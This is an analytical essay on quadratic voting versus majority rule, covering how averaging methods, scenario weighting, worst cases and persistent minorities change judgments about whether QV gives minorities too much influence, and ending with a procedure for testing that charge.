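| 40–50% | 45% | 68.7% | 34.3% | 82.3% |

A critic thinking of two evenly matched parties will conclude from the last row that QV gives minorities far too much influence, while a defender thinking of small factions will conclude from the first row that it gives them almost none. Averaged over the whole range, QV looks roughly proportional, but that depends on including tiny minorities. Leaving out minorities below about 16 percent makes the two averages equal, and leaving out more turns the comparison against QV.

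The average also depends on how often majorities adapt. For minorities of 40 to 50 percent, it equals their share of seats if majorities fail to adapt in about 31 percent of sessions. Over the full range of minority sizes, QV gives minorities less than their share on average, even if no majority ever adapts.

There is also no neutral default for choosing scenarios. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed computer experiments on elections with three or more candidates. Of the 130 papers in which voters ranked the candidates, 16.2 percent relied entirely on a model that picks every vote at random. Boehmer and colleagues call this model highly unrealistic and recommend using several sources of data. In a yes-or-no vote, the equivalent is to toss a coin for each voter. With 10,000 voters, the smaller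 side would then average about 49.6 percent of the vote. If a bloc of that size saved its credits, it could win 97 percent of bills against a majority that never adapted. This seemingly impartial method therefore puts nearly all the weight on near-even splits, where QV favors blocs most.

### Two ways to average a ratio

Suppose a 10 percent minority in one legislature wins 1.2 percent of bills, and a 49 percent minority in another wins 92 percent. The first wins 0.12 times its proportional share and the second wins 1.88 times. These ratios average 1.00, which looks fair, even though the minorities' shares of bills add up to 93.5 percentage points and their shares of seats to 59, a ratio of 1.59.

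With sizes spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent, the difference goes the other way. The ratio of the averages is 22.7 to 25, or 0.91, while the average of the ratios is 2(1 − ln 2), or 0.61. A minority group picked at random can expect to win 0.61 of its proportional share. If we instead pick a minority legislator at random from legislatures of equal size, that legislator's group can expect 0.91, because larger groups have more members and so come up more often. The 0.61 figure suits complaints about how QV treats groups, and 0.91 suits complaints about how it treats people.

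The choice can even change whether rare voters seem to have too much or too little influence. In the town with sixteen questions, three residents each vote on a single question and cast four votes where a regular voter casts one. The holiday cottage owner has the same stake as a regular voter, a shopkeeper has four times as much, and the nurse whose street the council wants to demolish has sixteen times as much. Relative to a regular voter, they have 4, 1 and 0.25 votes per unit of stake. The average is 1.75, which suggests that rare voters have too much influence. But together the three cast 12 votes for 21 units of stake, a ratio of 0.57, which suggests that they have too little.

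The average of 1.75 is misleading because a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so excesses pull the average further than shortfalls do. If we divide stake by votes instead, the three residents have 0.25, 1 and 4 units of stake per vote. The average is again 1.75, but it now suggests that they have too few votes. The geometric mean is 1 either way, because it treats four times too much and four times too little as equal and opposite errors. The figure of 0.57 does have a clear meaning, which is that the three would have too little combined weight if they all took the same side on one question.

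### Weyl's hundred cases

Weyl searched the widest range of scenarios, using the model in which supporters of a proposal care R times as much as its opponents and nobody knows how many supporters there are. For each scenario, he chose a value for R and a beta distribution for the level of support. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1, with two parameters that set where it peaks and how narrow it is. He then averaged over all levels of support, weighting each by the height of the curve.

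He tried more than 100 combinations. QV's expected inefficiency never exceeded 5 percent, while majority rule's was usually above 10 percent and in some cases approached 100 percent. When the curve was symmetric, so that people expected an even split, QV always did better than majority rule. When every level of support was equally likely, QV's inefficiency stayed below 3 percent, while majority rule's reached 25 percent.

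Majority rule did better than quadratic voting in some cases where people expected one side to be larger and the two sides cared about equally. The more lopsided the expectations, the wider the range of intensities over which majority rule did better. In one of Weyl's cases, people expect ten voters in eleven to support a proposal. His formula implies that majority rule is then better unless the opponents care at least roughly three and a half times as much as the supporters (or the supporters care more than ten times as much as the opponents, when the difference between the two rules is negligible). A critic can fairly cite this case, since the underdog effect gives a small group extra influence even when it cares no more than anyone else.

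In Weyl's example where stakes follow a bell curve around an unknown centre, majority rule makes no mistakes, while QV loses up to 2.2 percent by his formula, or 4.4 percent on the scale of his other figures. The loss is largest when individual stakes vary a great deal and people expect an average stake about 1.6 times as large as their uncertainty about it. When individual stakes vary only as much as people's uncertainty about the average, the loss is always below 0.5 percent by his formula, or 1 percent on the scale of his other figures.

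A symmetric curve can't include an intense minority, so this case tests QV only where majority rule doesn't need correcting. When the two sides' stakes cancel out on average, majority rule loses 10 percent of achievable welfare if stakes follow a bell curve, 24 percent in an example Weyl based on the same-sex marriage vote, and 43 percent in a version where a few people have enormous stakes. QV's inefficiency approaches zero in all three as the electorate grows, if voters don't misjudge their chances.

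Within each case, Weyl weights the scenarios by a beta curve that he chose himself instead of estimating from past elections. Only the Proposition 8 example uses a real vote, and he guessed the stakes in it. He did not weight the cases themselves. When he writes that QV does better for "most" parameter ranges (the quotation marks are his), he is counting parameter combinations without considering how common each one is. He acknowledges in his conclusion that he considered only a few specific examples of this kind of uncertainty.

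The ceiling of 5 percent is therefore the highest figure he found, and the choice of curves helped to keep it low. Suppose everyone cares equally about a proposal, and support will probably be near either 70 percent (a chance of three in ten) or 99 percent (seven in ten), with a slight chance of anything in between. People expect support of about 90 percent, so by Weyl's equation the proposal needs about 75 percent to pass in a very large electorate. It therefore fails when support is 70 percent, although everyone has the same stake. Expected inefficiency is 15 percent under QV and zero under majority rule. This two-humped curve might describe a proposal that is either uncontroversial or opposed by one large community, when nobody knows which.

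His search also leaves out most questions on which people share an interest but disagree about the facts. He sketches one such vote in which QV gives the right answer and majority rule doesn't. Liang's example of officials who vote against an audit counts against QV. The weight each example deserves depends on how often the people with the most at stake also have the best reason to hide what they know.

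### Counting decisions or counting stakes

Weyl's measure adds up the welfare lost over all levels of support and divides by the total achievable, so decisions with more at stake count for more. QV's advantage over majority rule is smaller if we count wrong decisions instead. When supporters care four times as much as opponents and every level of support is equally likely, majority rule picks the wrong side a little over twice as often as QV but loses five times as much welfare, because QV's mistakes happen in close contests, where choosing the wrong side loses little welfare.

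The bloc model shows the same pattern. If everyone cares equally about every bill, each of the bloc's victories is a mistake, so QV decides 22.7 percent of bills wrongly when minority sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent. But most of the mistakes happen when the minority is nearly as large as the majority, and choosing the slightly smaller side then loses little welfare. Overall, QV loses 9 percent of achievable welfare, while majority rule loses none because it is always right when stakes are equal.

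Which rule performs best sometimes depends on the measure. Suppose a large city holds 50 votes. On the 40 routine ones, everyone cares equally, and people expect about ten in eleven voters to be in favor but aren't sure. On the other ten, which are contested, supporters care four times as much as opponents, and any level of support is equally likely.

| Welfare lost | QV | One person, one vote |
|---|---|---|
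| Routine votes | 3.0% | 0% |
| Contested votes | 2.6% | 13.2% |
| Average, each vote counting equally | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Total loss over total achievable welfare | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Majority rule does slightly better than QV if each vote counts equally in the average. If welfare counts equally wherever it occurs, QV does much better, because the contested votes have about twice as much at stake per person. QV comes out ahead when more than about 22 percent of votes are contested under the first method, and more than 12 percent under the second.

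Weighting scenarios by welfare seems right to anyone who wants the greater total benefit, but it lets large electorates and expensive projects dominate the average, so a critic who cares about small towns might reasonably object. In the bridge example, the expected loss from a lone extremist is 2 percent of achievable welfare in the town of 10,000 and 0.02 percent in the city of a million. Over a hundred such towns and one such city, the average loss is 1.98 percent if each of the 101 votes counts equally and 1.01 percent if each dollar of achievable welfare does.

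### Averaging only over minority victories

Critics can also restrict the average to cases where QV changes the result. In the California simulations of Casella and Sanchez, welfare was lower than under majority rule in 31 percent of the elections that a minority won, compared with 9 percent of all elections. People can use the higher figure to judge how suspicious to be when a minority wins, but it is a poor guide to choosing a rule. If a rule let a minority win only once in a thousand votes, and only when it clearly deserved to, none of its minority victories would lower welfare, but the rule would be almost useless.

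The conditional figure also leaves out cases where a minority should have won but didn't. Majority rule never produces a minority victory, so none of its mistakes show up in this measure. Although 31 percent of minority victories under QV do harm, QV still raises total welfare unless the average loss from those victories is more than 2.2 times the average gain from the others.

An average over several questions can also hide differences between them. In the simulations from the QV sample, a minority deserved to win 18 percent of the time on immigration and 12 percent on bilingual classes. It almost never did on teachers' tenure or infrastructure projects, so QV had almost nothing to correct on those two questions. After Casella and Sanchez reweighted the sample to match the opinions of all their respondents on immigration, the immigration figure rose to 34 percent. A different set of propositions,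 or a few dozen different respondents, would have changed how much good QV could do.

### Worst cases

People who don't trust any set of weights may prefer to compare worst cases. Voting theorists often work this way. For instance, Georgescu and colleagues check voting rules against five criteria, and a single counterexample is enough for a rule to fail one. QV with several options fails a criterion called "no favourite betrayal", because a voter can sometimes get a better result by putting more votes on another option than on her favourite. Plurality voting, in which each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, fails it too, because a voter can sometimes do better by choosing a lesser evil over her favourite.

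This method works for criteria that a rule either meets or fails, but influence is a matter of degree. Looking at the worst single vote doesn't distinguish QV from majority rule, since either can pick the wrong side and lose everything at stake. It is more useful to compare the rules' average results within the worst kind of scenario. In a comparison like this, covering rare voters with one to sixteen times a regular voter's stake, QV's largest error was fourfold, while the other rules' was sixteenfold. This advantage matters much less if most rare voters are known to be like the cottage owner.

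Worst cases deserve extra weight when a mistake is hard to reverse. A town can change its parking rules with another vote next year, but it can't easily rebuild a demolished street. Averages make more sense for frequent, small decisions, where mistakes in different directions can cancel out over time.

### When the same people lose every time

Mistakes cancel out only if they fall on different people. Suppose 100 residents vote on ten questions, everyone cares equally, and every vote splits 70 to 30. In one town, opinions are unrelated from question to question, so a resident has about a six-in-a-million chance of losing all ten. In another, the same 30 people lose every time. Majority rule picks the welfare-maximising outcome on all ten questions in both towns, so its expected inefficiency, which averages over decisions, is zero in both and doesn't reflect the repeated losses in the second.

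*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that strict majority rule treats members of a persistent minority unequally, even though their votes count the same, because it ignores the power that comes from numbers. Democratic equality may then require institutions that give some people more formal weight, such as federalism. On this view, a group that regularly casts more than its proportional share of votes on one question may still have too little influence overall.

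Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a related problem, which they call the paradox of the referenda. "No" can win every question even though every voter would prefer "yes" to win them all. Suppose each of three projects is worth 5 to a different resident and −1 to each of the other two. All three projects lose by two votes to one, but if they all passed, everyone would be 3 better off. Each vote against a project looks reasonable, and the loss to everyone appears only when the three results are added together.

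Researchers who study "perpetual voting", or repeated group decisions, have developed measures for this. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out every week and would always go to the pizza place under majority rule. The computer scientist Martin Lackner, who introduced the topic in 2020, suggested measuring "dry spells", the number of times in a row that a person can lose. Under majority rule, a permanent minority's dry spell never ends. A bloc of a third that won 24 bills in 100 under QV could keep its losing streaks to at most four bills by spacing its wins evenly, but a regular pattern would soon make its targets predictable.

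*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) compares voting rules that take past results into account, both with full turnout and when some voters are absent. Perpetual Phragmén guarantees groups at least their proportional share of wins over time, and Perpetual Consensus stops any group from getting more than its share. QV guarantees neither, since in the bloc model small minorities fall short of their share and large ones can exceed it.

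These rules adjust people's influence according to how often they have won or lost, but QV does not. Voters don't get back the credits they spend on a lost vote, so a minority that keeps spending credits and losing has fewer left for the next one. Still, QV spread victories more evenly than majority rule in the California simulations. Where a minority won something, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was on average 8 percent lower under QV in the original sample and 12 percent lower after reweighting. These drops are modest, and their size is uncertain because the results varied widely.

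### A procedure for testing the charge

A town, party or organisation that is considering QV can test the fifth premise for its own decisions.

1. Choose a standard of fair influence and the quantity that goes with it before calculating anything. For votes in proportion to stakes, use the share of achievable welfare lost. For victories in proportion to numbers, use the share of decisions each group wins.
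2. Take the scenarios from past decisions as far as possible. For each one, write down the size of the two sides, who took part, who votes on few questions, and whether the losers had also lost the time before. Add scenarios that old records can't contain, such as a bloc that saves credits.
3. Give each scenario a low and a high estimate of how much more the smaller side cared. Include one version in which the majority adapts and one in which it doesn't.
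4. Run QV, one person, one vote and any modified design, such as a cap on votes per question, on the same scenarios. Comparing rules on different samples is how majority rule came to capture 95 percent of the welfare in one of the California groups and far less in the other.
5. Average the results twice, once counting every decision equally and once counting stakes. If the two averages favour different rules, decide which one fits the standard from step 1.
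6. Work out how common the unfavourable scenarios would have to be to reverse the result. This break-even figure is easier to judge than an exact set of weights.
7. List how many decisions each group wins and its longest run of defeats, since the averages leave this out.

Suppose the same 55 members of a 100-member council oppose the same 45 on every bill. Under one person, one vote, the 45 never win. Under QV, they win up to 67 percent of bills if the majority never adapts, and about 33 percent if it plays well. If the council wants each side to win in proportion to its numbers, QV gives the minority too much only if the majority fails to adapt in more than about 34 percent of sessions. A council with a party whip and published voting records can probably judge whether that happens. If the council wants votes in proportion to stakes, the 45 deserve to win a bill only if each of them has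 at least 1.22 times as much at stake as each opponent. The council would need to know how much they care about the bills they target, which it can't learn from their voting records.
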